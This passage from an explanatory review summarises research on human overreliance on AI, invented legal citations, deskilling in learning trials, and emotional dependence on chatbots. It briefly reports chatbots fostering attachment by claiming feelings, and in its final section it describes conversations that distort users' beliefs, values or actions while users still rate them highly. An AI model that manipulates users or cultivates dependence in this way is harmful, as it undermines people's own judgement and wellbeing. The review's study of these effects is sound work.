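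Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, people will become worse at checking AI as it becomes better than them at the task, even if they keep all the practice Bainbridge feared they would lose.

More recent evidence on generative AI is similar. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to search for papers and extract 1,955 comparisons from 420 of them. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 comparisons also tested the AI alone, and in these, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. But results varied widely between experiments, and the AI agents may have misread some papers, since people checked only 30 papers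 at each stage.

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people using GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. Even on questions that GPT-4o couldn't solve by itself, they did better with its help than without it. The paper attributes this to a skill that combines getting useful information from the AI, checking for errors and knowing when to rely on it. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and people may find it harder to improve on the much stronger models of late 2026.

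An August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA argued that AI alone may soon provide better care than physicians who use it, at least in some parts of medicine, according to Medical Economics. But average scores are not enough to settle whether a hospital should remove the physician, because in most of these experiments a fatal mistake counts no more than a trivial one.

### Showing sources and explanations

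Sources can help people reject an AI's wrong answers, while explanations make people more likely to accept its answers, whether right or wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested both on 308 American adults. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, with help from a fictional AI system that was wrong half the time. The table shows how often people gave the right answer.

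| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

When the AI was wrong and gave sources but no explanation, people answered correctly ten percentage points more often, but they still accepted 68% of its wrong answers. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. When the AI was wrong, people also spent longer on questions with sources (1.39 minutes, compared with 0.89 without), though 189 of the 308 people never opened a source.

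The best display depends on how often the AI is right. If people behaved the same way with a system that was right 90% of the time, they would answer about 74% of questions correctly with both explanations and sources, and about 69% with sources alone. Sources alone would lead to more right answers only if the AI were right less than about 57% of the time. A designer who cares most about catching the AI's errors might still choose sources alone for a more accurate system, and accept more wrong answers overall.

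The sources in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, so they often contradicted a wrong answer. The physicians using CORA did well when they saw that the sources didn't support its answer, but sources that seemed to support a wrong answer helped them little. Sources are most useful when they are easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants in all, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking an answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch.

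### Expressing uncertainty

Warnings and signs of uncertainty can reduce overreliance, but they often make people reject good advice too. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three measures on 400 people who attempted logic problems from a law school admission test and estimated quantities from images. The measures were a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain parts of the answer, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. All three reduced overreliance but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. In some conditions, people became more confident after making the wrong choice about whether to rely on the AI. According to *PaperTrail* (2026), the highlighting and the implied answers often took people more time.

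A more specific warning worked better for physicians. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in the advice for three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a score and coloured traffic light rating its advice on each case. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it's unclear which helped.

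The traffic light may work less well outside the trial. It showed the average rating from three language models of different families, and the researchers had planted the errors themselves. Other models may easily spot an error that a person inserted but miss one that ChatGPT makes naturally, because they tend to make it too.

### Making people answer first

Another remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Researchers call measures like this, which interrupt automatic acceptance, "cognitive forcing functions". *AI Watchdog* concludes that, in tasks with a single decision, they reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do. But it cites a study of 373 people judging the risk that psychiatric patients would be violent, in which none of three forcing methods worked.

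The physicians in CORA's trial all answered before seeing CORA's answer, but when CORA was wrong they still abandoned about a third of their correct answers. It is also unclear whether the order matters much in diagnosis. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Physicians did better with either arrangement than with conventional resources, but neither arrangement was clearly better than the AI alone.

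According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), earlier research found that people often considered the most effective ways of forcing users to think frustrating, complex or cumbersome. Requiring people to answer before they see the AI's answer adds little work when the task is to label an invoice. But an accountant who had to write a whole report before seeing the AI's draft would save no time by using it, so an office under pressure would probably drop the rule.

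### Invented citations in court

Outside the laboratory, the best-documented failures to catch AI's errors are court filings that cite cases a language model invented. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) recounts how a Manhattan judge sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for such a filing in *Mata v. Avianca*. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about invented material. It contained 2,334 cases in late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most of the cases involve people representing themselves.

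The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools.

Delays in finding cases may explain some of the fall. The database held 690 cases in mid-December 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), and the quarterly figures for 2026 add up to 1,390. The remaining 254 cases are far more than the last two weeks of December would produce at the usual pace. Many were probably older cases that Charlotin found late, so the latest quarterly figures may also grow.

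Nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI, so even a complete count of filings with invented citations would not give the rate among AI-assisted filings. If 400 filings in a quarter contained invented cases, the rate would be 0.4% out of 100,000 AI-assisted filings but 0.04% out of a million. Charlotin thinks there are not "that many cases, all things considered", but without the total, nobody can tell whether the rate is low or high.

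The numerator is also uncertain, because Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It misses filings whose invented material nobody noticed, and those where a judge noticed a false citation but ignored it. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) classifies 64% of 100 British entries as involving people or companies without a lawyer and 18% as involving lawyers. As Lee warns, these shares don't show which group makes more errors, because they depend on how many filings each group makes and how closely courts check those filings.

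Experiments can measure how often a model invents citations, because researchers know how many it produced. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) asked eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT to write legal documents like those that had got people into trouble, and checked more than 8,000 citations against legal databases. GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented 6.57% of its citations, a higher share than an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. If each citation independently had that chance of being invented, about half of documents with ten citations would contain at least one invented case. But this is the rate before anyone checks the document, and newer models may do better.

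*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimated how often invented references appear in scientific papers. For papers written before language models came into use, it measured the share of references that matched no known publication, usually because of an ordinary mistake. It treated any later rise above that share as a sign of invented references. Researchers could use the same method on random samples of court filings. To learn how well lawyers check AI's work, they would also need the drafts, because an invented case that a lawyer catches and deletes never reaches the court.

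## Experiments on what people can do once AI is taken away

People who practise with an AI assistant that gives them answers often do worse without it than people who practised alone, but those who practise with an AI tutor that gives hints and explanations usually do as well or better. Researchers have mostly tested people minutes or weeks after they used AI, so these experiments are better evidence about learning than about whether years of use weakens skills people already have.

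Three different problems can look the same on the day an AI service stops working:

- **A temporary drop.** An experienced accountant finds it slow and tedious to write a report alone and does it badly, but is back to normal by the end of the week.
- **Failure to learn.** A trainee who has only ever approved AI's drafts can't write a report, because they never learned how.
- **Loss of an established skill.** An accountant who wrote good reports for ten years, then approved AI's drafts for three, finds that the ability has gone and takes months to rebuild.

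A temporary drop in performance matters most in an emergency, when there is no time to get back into practice. Failure to learn causes most of its harm years later, as the people who trained without AI retire. The term "deskilling" covers both failure to learn and loss of an established skill, but evidence of one is not evidence of the other. To tell the three problems apart, researchers have to measure people's skills before they use AI and test them again some time after they stop.

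### When the assistant disappears

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three randomised online experiments with a total of 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, everyone worked through 15 fraction problems. One group had a GPT-5 chat assistant for the first 12. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers removed it without warning for the last three problems. The control group worked alone throughout. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on how many they got right.

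The table shows how each group did on the final three problems, which everyone attempted without AI.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after using AI | Solved, control | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

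The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large because of how Liu and colleagues excluded people. To remove anyone who couldn't do basic fractions, they dropped participants who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But people with the assistant could pass this test by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, which left a larger share of weak participants in the AI group.

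This alone could produce a large gap. Suppose a quarter of the people in each group were bad at fractions and would solve 10% of the final problems, while the rest would solve 74%. If the control group lost its weak members and the AI group kept them, the control group would score 74% and the AI group 58%, even if using AI had done no harm.

The second experiment fixed this by giving everyone three easy fraction problems before anyone had access to AI. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved none of them or failed the attention check, which removed 41 from each group. They also gave the control group a side panel of worked examples and removed it before the final problems, so that both groups lost something from their screens. The gap in solve rates shrank to six points, which is unlikely to be due to chance, though the difference in skipping could easily be. Among people who had solved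 all three easy problems, the gap in solve rates was seven points.

The third experiment, which used reading questions from practice material for a US college admission test, gives better evidence that people give up sooner after using AI. However, it had far fewer participants and only one pretest question. Skipped questions counted as wrong, so extra skipping could account for up to seven points of the 13-point gap between the groups.

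### People who asked for answers

In the second experiment, 61% of the people with the assistant said they had used it mainly to get answers. They later solved 65% of the final problems on their own, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints or clarification and 77% for the control group. They also skipped more problems than the other two groups.

Participants chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so these results don't show that copying answers made people do worse. People who wanted to finish quickly may have been more likely both to ask for answers and to skip hard problems later. The 12% who said they hadn't used the assistant solved 89%, well above the control group. The assistant can hardly have improved their arithmetic if they didn't use it, so they were probably more able or more determined from the start. The groups had done about equally well on the pretest,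 but its three easy problems can't measure ability or determination very precisely.

Because Liu and colleagues randomly chose who got AI, we can estimate how large the effect of copying would be if it were the whole explanation. If the assistant made no difference to people who asked for hints or ignored it, the people who asked for answers would have solved about 75% of the problems without the assistant. Copying would then have lowered their score by ten points. To find out whether it did, researchers would have to randomly assign people to get answers or hints.

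Liu and colleagues suggest that people who get answers in seconds start to find unaided work unusually slow, and that people who never struggle with a problem don't discover what they can do. Nobody in these experiments took a later test, so the drop in performance could have faded within hours. Missed practice could also explain part of the gap. The control group had just worked through 11 problems and seen the correct solution whenever they made a mistake, while many people in the AI group had worked through few or none.

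The results can't show that adults lost their knowledge of fractions. People who asked for answers scored 11 points lower on the final problems than on the pretest, but two of the three final problems took several steps, while the pretest problems took only one.

### Learning less in the first place

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) gives clearer evidence of a failure to learn, because its participants had no relevant skill to lose. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that none of them had used. All could search the web, and half also had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the full solution. Afterwards everyone took a quiz without AI.

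The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of a possible 27, a difference of about 15%, although Shen and Tamkin put it at 17%. On average, AI didn't save a significant amount of time either, partly because some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

The gap was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code, the skill a programmer needs to check AI's work. During the tasks, a typical programmer without AI ran into three errors and had to fix them, while a typical programmer with AI ran into one. Shen and Tamkin think this extra practice at fixing errors explains much of the gap.

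Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, tested two versions of GPT-4 on nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, and students practised it and then took an exam on very similar problems without help. Some classes practised with only their books and notes, some had a plain chatbot, and some had a tutor version that had the correct solution and a list of common mistakes and was instructed to give hints rather than answers.

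| Version | Score in practice | Score on the exam without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 28% | 32% |
| Plain chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Tutor version | 65% | 32% |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%, or about five points out of 100. The tutor version more than doubled practice scores but had no detectable effect on exam scores.

When Bastani and colleagues sent the plain chatbot the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", it answered correctly only 51% of the time. But exam scores suffered about as much on topics where its reasoning was usually sound as on topics where it was usually faulty, so the researchers mainly blame copying. Students who had used the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those who had used the tutor version wrongly thought they had done better on the exam. Users' own reports of whether their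 skills have atrophied may be equally unreliable.

Because the students took each exam straight after practising, the lower scores could include a temporary drop as well as a failure to learn. Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, left enough time for a temporary drop to pass. He gave 120 business students in Brazil two weeks to prepare a short presentation on a topic in AI, half of them with ChatGPT and the rest without AI. On a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT group averaged 57.5% and the others 68.5%.

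Barcaui concludes that students who used ChatGPT forgot faster, but his trial can't show this because nobody took a test at the start of the 45 days. His graph of forgetting sets both groups at 100% on the first day, but the ChatGPT group may have learned less and then forgotten at the same rate. Only 85 of the 120 students took the final test, and Barcaui didn't check whether the comparison group had avoided AI. If some had used it, the true effect could be larger than he measured.

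The ChatGPT group also reported studying for an average of 3.2 hours, compared with 5.8 for the others. Adjusting for study time cut the 11-point gap to 6.5 points, but this result may be unreliable because the study-time figures are inconsistent. Barcaui reports a test statistic of 4.92 for the difference in study time, while the averages and standard deviations printed beside it imply about 10.8.

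### Essays and brain activity

The best-known study of this kind, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025) by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab, recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. People who wrote with ChatGPT showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble remembering them, according to *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on a tool for reflecting on one's use of AI. Information Age's *Using ChatGPT can dull your brain* reports that their essays were "mostly copy-paste" by the end of the four-month study.

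People who paste in an essay have less to think about and remember than people who write one, so most of these results are unsurprising and don't show that anyone lost an ability. Some effects seemed to linger when ChatGPT users later wrote without it, which is more relevant. But only 18 of the 54 people returned for that final session, and they were split into two groups, one of which was using ChatGPT for the first time. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) also criticised the small sample, the analysis of the brain recordings, inconsistent reporting of results and a lack of transparency about procedures in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*. The study is weak evidence that writing with ChatGPT harms the brain, and it doesn't give a good estimate of how much ChatGPT affects later writing.

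### Trials in which AI improved learning

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that using an ordinary chatbot can help people do better later without it. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. About half could use ChatGPT. On a test without AI straight afterwards, these students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and they also wrote better essays without AI.

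The immediate test had only five questions, so the gain was about a third of a question per student. But the gain was still there a week later, in essays as well as test scores, which suggests that students had learned something. Students with access to AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching for information. Unlike the Turkish students, they estimated the average effect of AI on their scores fairly accurately.

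How students used ChatGPT seemed to matter here too. Most used it to explain concepts, and they kept an advantage a week later. Those who had it write for them submitted better essays in the first session but did no better than the control group when they wrote alone. This comparison has the same weakness as the one in Liu and colleagues' experiment, because students chose how to use AI. Probably fewer than ten people mainly had ChatGPT write for them.

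Tutors designed for teaching have produced larger gains. KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* describes a 2023 trial with fewer than 200 students, who learned more than twice as much from an AI tutor in their rooms as from their usual class, and in less time. The class was a demanding comparison because it used active learning, in which students work on problems rather than just listen. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) notes that the tutor included structured material and teaching guidance, and that the trial measured immediate gains. Harvard physics students may also be better than most at learning alone.

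AI has also matched human tutors in several short trials:

- In Pardos and Bhandari's *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024), 274 people practised mathematics with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, but the difference between the two kinds of hints could be chance.
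- In *StudentBench* (2026), an hour with an AI tutor or a human tutor led to equivalent gains on questions from the GRE, an American graduate admission test. The tutors never saw the final questions. The researchers excluded sessions in which students made little effort, so the result may not hold for less motivated learners.
- In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial by Google and the mathematics platform Eedi with 165 British pupils, those who received AI-drafted messages did at least as well as those who chatted with human tutors. Expert tutors checked every message and approved 76.4% with almost no changes, so this was not a test of AI working alone.

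*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes a trial in which students also wrote better answers after using an AI tutor for British science exams than after ordinary revision. The company that makes the tutor, Medly, paid for the evaluation. Some students dropped out, the follow-up was short, and the evaluators recommend repeating the trial.

Students can do better work with AI without learning more. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports a trial in a university course on mathematical proof, in which 75 students got access to AI chatbots earlier than 78 others. The early group submitted better homework. On an exam without AI, the early group averaged 69.95 and the others 71.52, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

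### Why the results differ

The best evidence that design matters comes from the Turkish school, where classes were randomly assigned different versions of the same model. Students who had used the tutor version scored about five points higher on the exam than those who had used the plain chatbot. The tutor version withheld answers and had correct solutions to work from, and either or both of these differences could explain the result. But accuracy alone can't be enough, because people in Liu and colleagues' second experiment did worse after using GPT-5, even though it had the right answer to every fraction problem.

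More capable models may therefore remove one cause of poor learning but strengthen another, because students have more reason to copy from a chatbot that is nearly always right. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines the results of many experiments, found no significant difference between ChatGPT's versions in their effect on learning.

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed results for 770 high-school students in Taipei who took a five-month programming course. All of them had an AI tutor instructed not to give answers until a student had made a serious effort. For half of the students, software also chose the difficulty of each new problem, based on their conversations with the tutor and their attempts at earlier problems. The others got a fixed sequence. The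 students with personalised problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a final exam taken without AI. The Hechinger Report notes that beginners gained more than students who already knew some Python, and that all the students had volunteered. Since everyone had AI during the course, the trial can't show whether students would have learned more or less without it.

Study time may explain much of the difference in results between the Brazilian and Middlebury trials. Contractor and Reyes gave everyone the same 35 minutes, so students with ChatGPT could use the time it saved to read more. Barcaui let students decide how long to study, and the ChatGPT group reported studying for little more than half as long as the others. Students could learn more per hour with a chatbot and still end up knowing less if they stop studying sooner. A school that lets students use AI for homework could respond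 by setting a study time or assigning harder work.

The kind of task also matters. The Middlebury students had to understand a topic well enough to write about it, and many wanted explanations. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's trial were told to finish as fast as they could, which encourages people to take the answer and move on. Even so, the seven programmers who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65% on the quiz, while the four who had AI write all their code averaged 39%. The seven took only two and a half minutes longer on average, but such small groups give only a rough idea of the difference.

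### Has anyone shown the loss of an established skill?

None of these trials shows that using AI makes people lose a skill they had already mastered, because the trials were either too short or taught people something new.

| Trial | Time using AI | Wait before the test without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues | Under 15 minutes | None |
| Shen and Tamkin | Up to 35 minutes | None |
| Bastani and colleagues | Part of four class sessions | None |
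| Contractor and Reyes | Up to 35 minutes | None, then about a week |
| Barcaui | Up to two weeks | 45 days |
| Chung and colleagues | Five months | Exam at the end of the course |

Records of real use cover longer periods. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) used data from a commercial learning platform covering almost three years after ChatGPT's release. It compared problems that students could easily hand to a chatbot with problems they couldn't, and supervised work with unsupervised work. It concluded that students spent less time on mathematics problems and learned less from them. The students were not randomly assigned to use AI, so other changes over those years could have contributed. The study also didn't test whether experienced people forget what they already know.

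Evidence about people who are already skilled is scarce and mixed. A study of doctors who perform colonoscopies suggested that they became less skilled after using AI, but it was observational. Contractor and Reyes describe a trial by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Senior lawyers may be better at recognising good ideas in the AI's drafts and reusing them in their own work. If so, AI could improve experts' skills for a while and still prevent beginners from acquiring them.

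*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that current evidence doesn't prove AI is eroding learning at scale, because controlled studies are too small and companies' records of AI use don't measure what people learn. Similar evidence is missing on whether AI erodes skills people already have. A proper test would measure the unaided work of people who can already do a job, such as accountants who write good reports, then randomly assign some to use AI every day for a year or more and the rest to work without it. Both groups would then write reports without AI, and write more a few weeks later. If the AI group caught up after a little practice, their skill had only become rusty, but if they were still behind months later, they had lost something harder to rebuild.

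Such a trial would be expensive, and its comparison group would have to avoid AI the whole time. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

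## Emotional dependence on chatbots and deference to them

Trials have had mixed results on whether chatbots ease loneliness or add to it, and most of the measured effects are small. People become more attached to chatbots that behave like friends, but their wellbeing doesn't improve. Records of real conversations also show a small share of users letting a chatbot confirm strange beliefs, pass judgement on their partners or write their most personal messages. Users tend to rate these conversations highly, which is a problem for companies that train AI on users' approval.

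### Heavy use and loneliness

Safety researchers at OpenAI and a team at MIT tested how ChatGPT affects people's emotional lives. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes their four-week trial, in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

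None of the assigned conditions had a detectable effect on any of the four outcomes. The researchers were surprised that voice made no difference, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. The trial could have missed small effects, because each of the nine combinations of voice and topic had only about 109 people. Everyone used ChatGPT, so the trial also can't show whether using it is better or worse for people than not using it.

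People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. Those who trusted it more, or found it more appealing as company, also tended to be more emotionally dependent on it.

This doesn't show that heavy use harmed anyone. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may talk to a chatbot every evening and finish the month lonelier than they began, even if the conversations helped a little. To separate cause from effect, researchers would have to randomly assign how much each person uses a chatbot, or at least follow people long enough to see whether the heavy use or the loneliness comes first.

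Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. People who increased their use of chatbots for company went on to feel lonelier, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn finds it intuitive that lonely people turn to AI and more surprising that AI may then make them lonelier. The finding that chatbot use predicts loneliness is the less certain of the two because it rests on one survey question.

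People with few friends may be the most at risk. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes research in which people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower wellbeing. This may be because a chatbot is a poor substitute for a friend, or because people confide in one when they are already unhappy.

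### Chatbots that behave like friends

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI, has tested what happens when a chatbot tries to build a relationship with its user. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered Llama-3.1-70B, a model that anyone can download, with a "steering vector". This is a pattern that researchers add to or subtract from a model's internal activity to change how it behaves. Adding the vector made the model warmer, so that it joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and confided in the user, and subtracting it made the model cold and formal.

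The researchers made five versions of the model, from very cold to very warm, and randomly assigned one to each of 2,028 British adults. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomized whether each person discussed emotional and personal matters or British policy, and whether the model could draw on earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

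The table shows average differences, in points on a scale from 0 to 100, among people who took part for the full month.

| What people reported | Warm versions compared with cold | Emotional topics compared with policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The chatbot was engaging | +7.4 | +0.6 |
| The chatbot was helpful | +0.2 | −4.3 |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Acting on its advice, or wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions | +2.7 | +8.6 |
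| Feeling comfortable sharing personal information | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |

The differences of 0.6 and 0.2 points could easily be chance. Topic mattered more than warmth for whether people turned to the chatbot with their problems, though part of that gap is expected, because a policy debate gives people little advice to act on. Letting the model remember earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes.

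Kirk and colleagues measured attachment mainly by how sad people felt each week when their conversations ended. This was a sensible measure, since some users had grieved when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. People who used warm versions of the chatbot were six points sadder on average than people who used cold ones. Sadness rose over the month with every version, and faster with warm ones, but most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access.

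Meanwhile, the warm versions became less enjoyable. In the first conversation, people found them 11 points more engaging than the cold versions, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to four points. People also felt less understood as the weeks went by. Kirk and colleagues compare this to dependence on other things, such as gambling, where people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less.

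In the study, 23% of participants became sadder about conversations ending while liking the chatbot less. That figure means little by itself, because about a quarter would have shown this pattern if both measures had drifted at random. The difference between versions is more informative. The pattern was about four percentage points more common with a warm version than with a cold one (one extra case for every 23 people), and about nine points more common when people had both a warm version and emotional conversations (one for every 11).

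Four weeks of short conversations can't show addiction. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. The review concluded that the studies do not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction, although people can form bonds that matter to them.

Attachment also brought no lasting benefit. People felt slightly better just after talking to a warm version, but after a month their emotional health was no different from that of people with a cold one. The estimate was precise enough that a difference of more than 0.05 standard deviations in either direction is unlikely. People who discussed emotional matters had slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed policy. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026)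 reports that in another of the Institute's trials, by Luettgau and colleagues, people readily followed personal advice from AI but were no better off in the long run.

Kirk and colleagues found that people became most attached to a moderately warm chatbot, and that the warmest version put people off. They also used an AI model to score 100 other models released from 2023 to 2025, and found that newer ones tended to be warmer. On their scale from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), the typical 2025 model was at about 0.3, and attachment was strongest at 0.5. If companies kept making chatbots a little warmer, they would at first move closer to the level at which people become most attached.

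At the end of the month, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had talked to it only once, which implies that about 28% of that group said goodbye. So much of this behaviour may be ordinary politeness, which many people extend to machines. The researchers also didn't randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

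### Trials in which chatbots helped

Other researchers have found that chatbots can ease loneliness, at least briefly. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues that lasted a day or a week, AI companions reduced loneliness about as much as contact with another person, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review.

A trial by Li and colleagues with first-year university students had a different result. Some students texted a chatbot and others texted a randomly chosen person. 404 Media reports that only texting a person had a significant effect on loneliness. In UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), Dunn, the senior researcher, points out that students have plenty of chances to meet people. A chatbot might do more for someone who has few, such as an isolated elderly person.

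Distressed people may also benefit if the chatbot has suitable instructions. *Conversational AI Agents for Mental Well-Being* (2025) describes a pilot trial with 60 Afghan women. Some used GPT-4 with instructions to listen with empathy, some used ordinary GPT-4, and the rest joined a waiting list. The researchers concluded that the women's improvement depended more on the supportive instructions than on the model itself. Each group had only about 20 women, so the trial gives only a rough idea of how large the benefit was. It also can't show whether the women would have come to depend on the chatbot if they had kept using it.

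In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), Guingrich and Graziano asked 183 people either to chat with an AI companion or to play word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. This is evidence against the claim that chatbots are inherently addictive. But people worry about those who seek out chatbots for company, and they may respond differently from participants told to use one.

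### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They used software to block more than thirty AI assistants on participants' computers, for two weeks in one randomly chosen group and for one day in the other. Most participants used AI mainly for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of their conversations dealt with relationships or personal reflection.

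Loneliness fell by 0.1 standard deviations more in the two-week group. This is a small change, which would move a person of average loneliness from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The two-week group also met more people in person and felt better supported, but their mood and general wellbeing did not improve detectably. They did not spend significantly more or less time working.

Zhao and colleagues think that AI replaces some everyday contact between people. When they asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed, 7.7% of answers mentioned turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. Someone who asks a colleague how to fix a spreadsheet may stay to chat, so asking AI instead could reduce social contact even though it isn't emotional use. People who had used ChatGPT for longer benefited more from the break, but people who used it more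 each day did not.

Two weeks after the break ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. This figure is less reliable because 76% of the two-week group answered the final survey but only 66% of the one-day group did, and the people who dropped out may have differed between the groups. Participants also knew how long their break from AI was, and may have expected a longer one to make them feel better. Everyone had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so the trial probably missed the people who depend on it most, because they would have refused the offer.

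### Deference in 1.5 million Claude conversations

People can depend on a chatbot for its judgement as well as its company. Sharma and colleagues, from Anthropic and the University of Toronto, used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort what users believe, what they judge to be right or what they do.

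Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot could distort the person's beliefs by telling them the forest is worthless scrub when it is home to endangered species. It could distort their value judgement by pressing them to put the local economy first when they care more about wildlife. Or it could distort their action by writing a public comment for them that doesn't express what they think. This problem differs from deskilling because the person may keep all their skills in each case. The researchers count lost skills as this kind of harm only if people need those skills to see the world accurately or act on their values.

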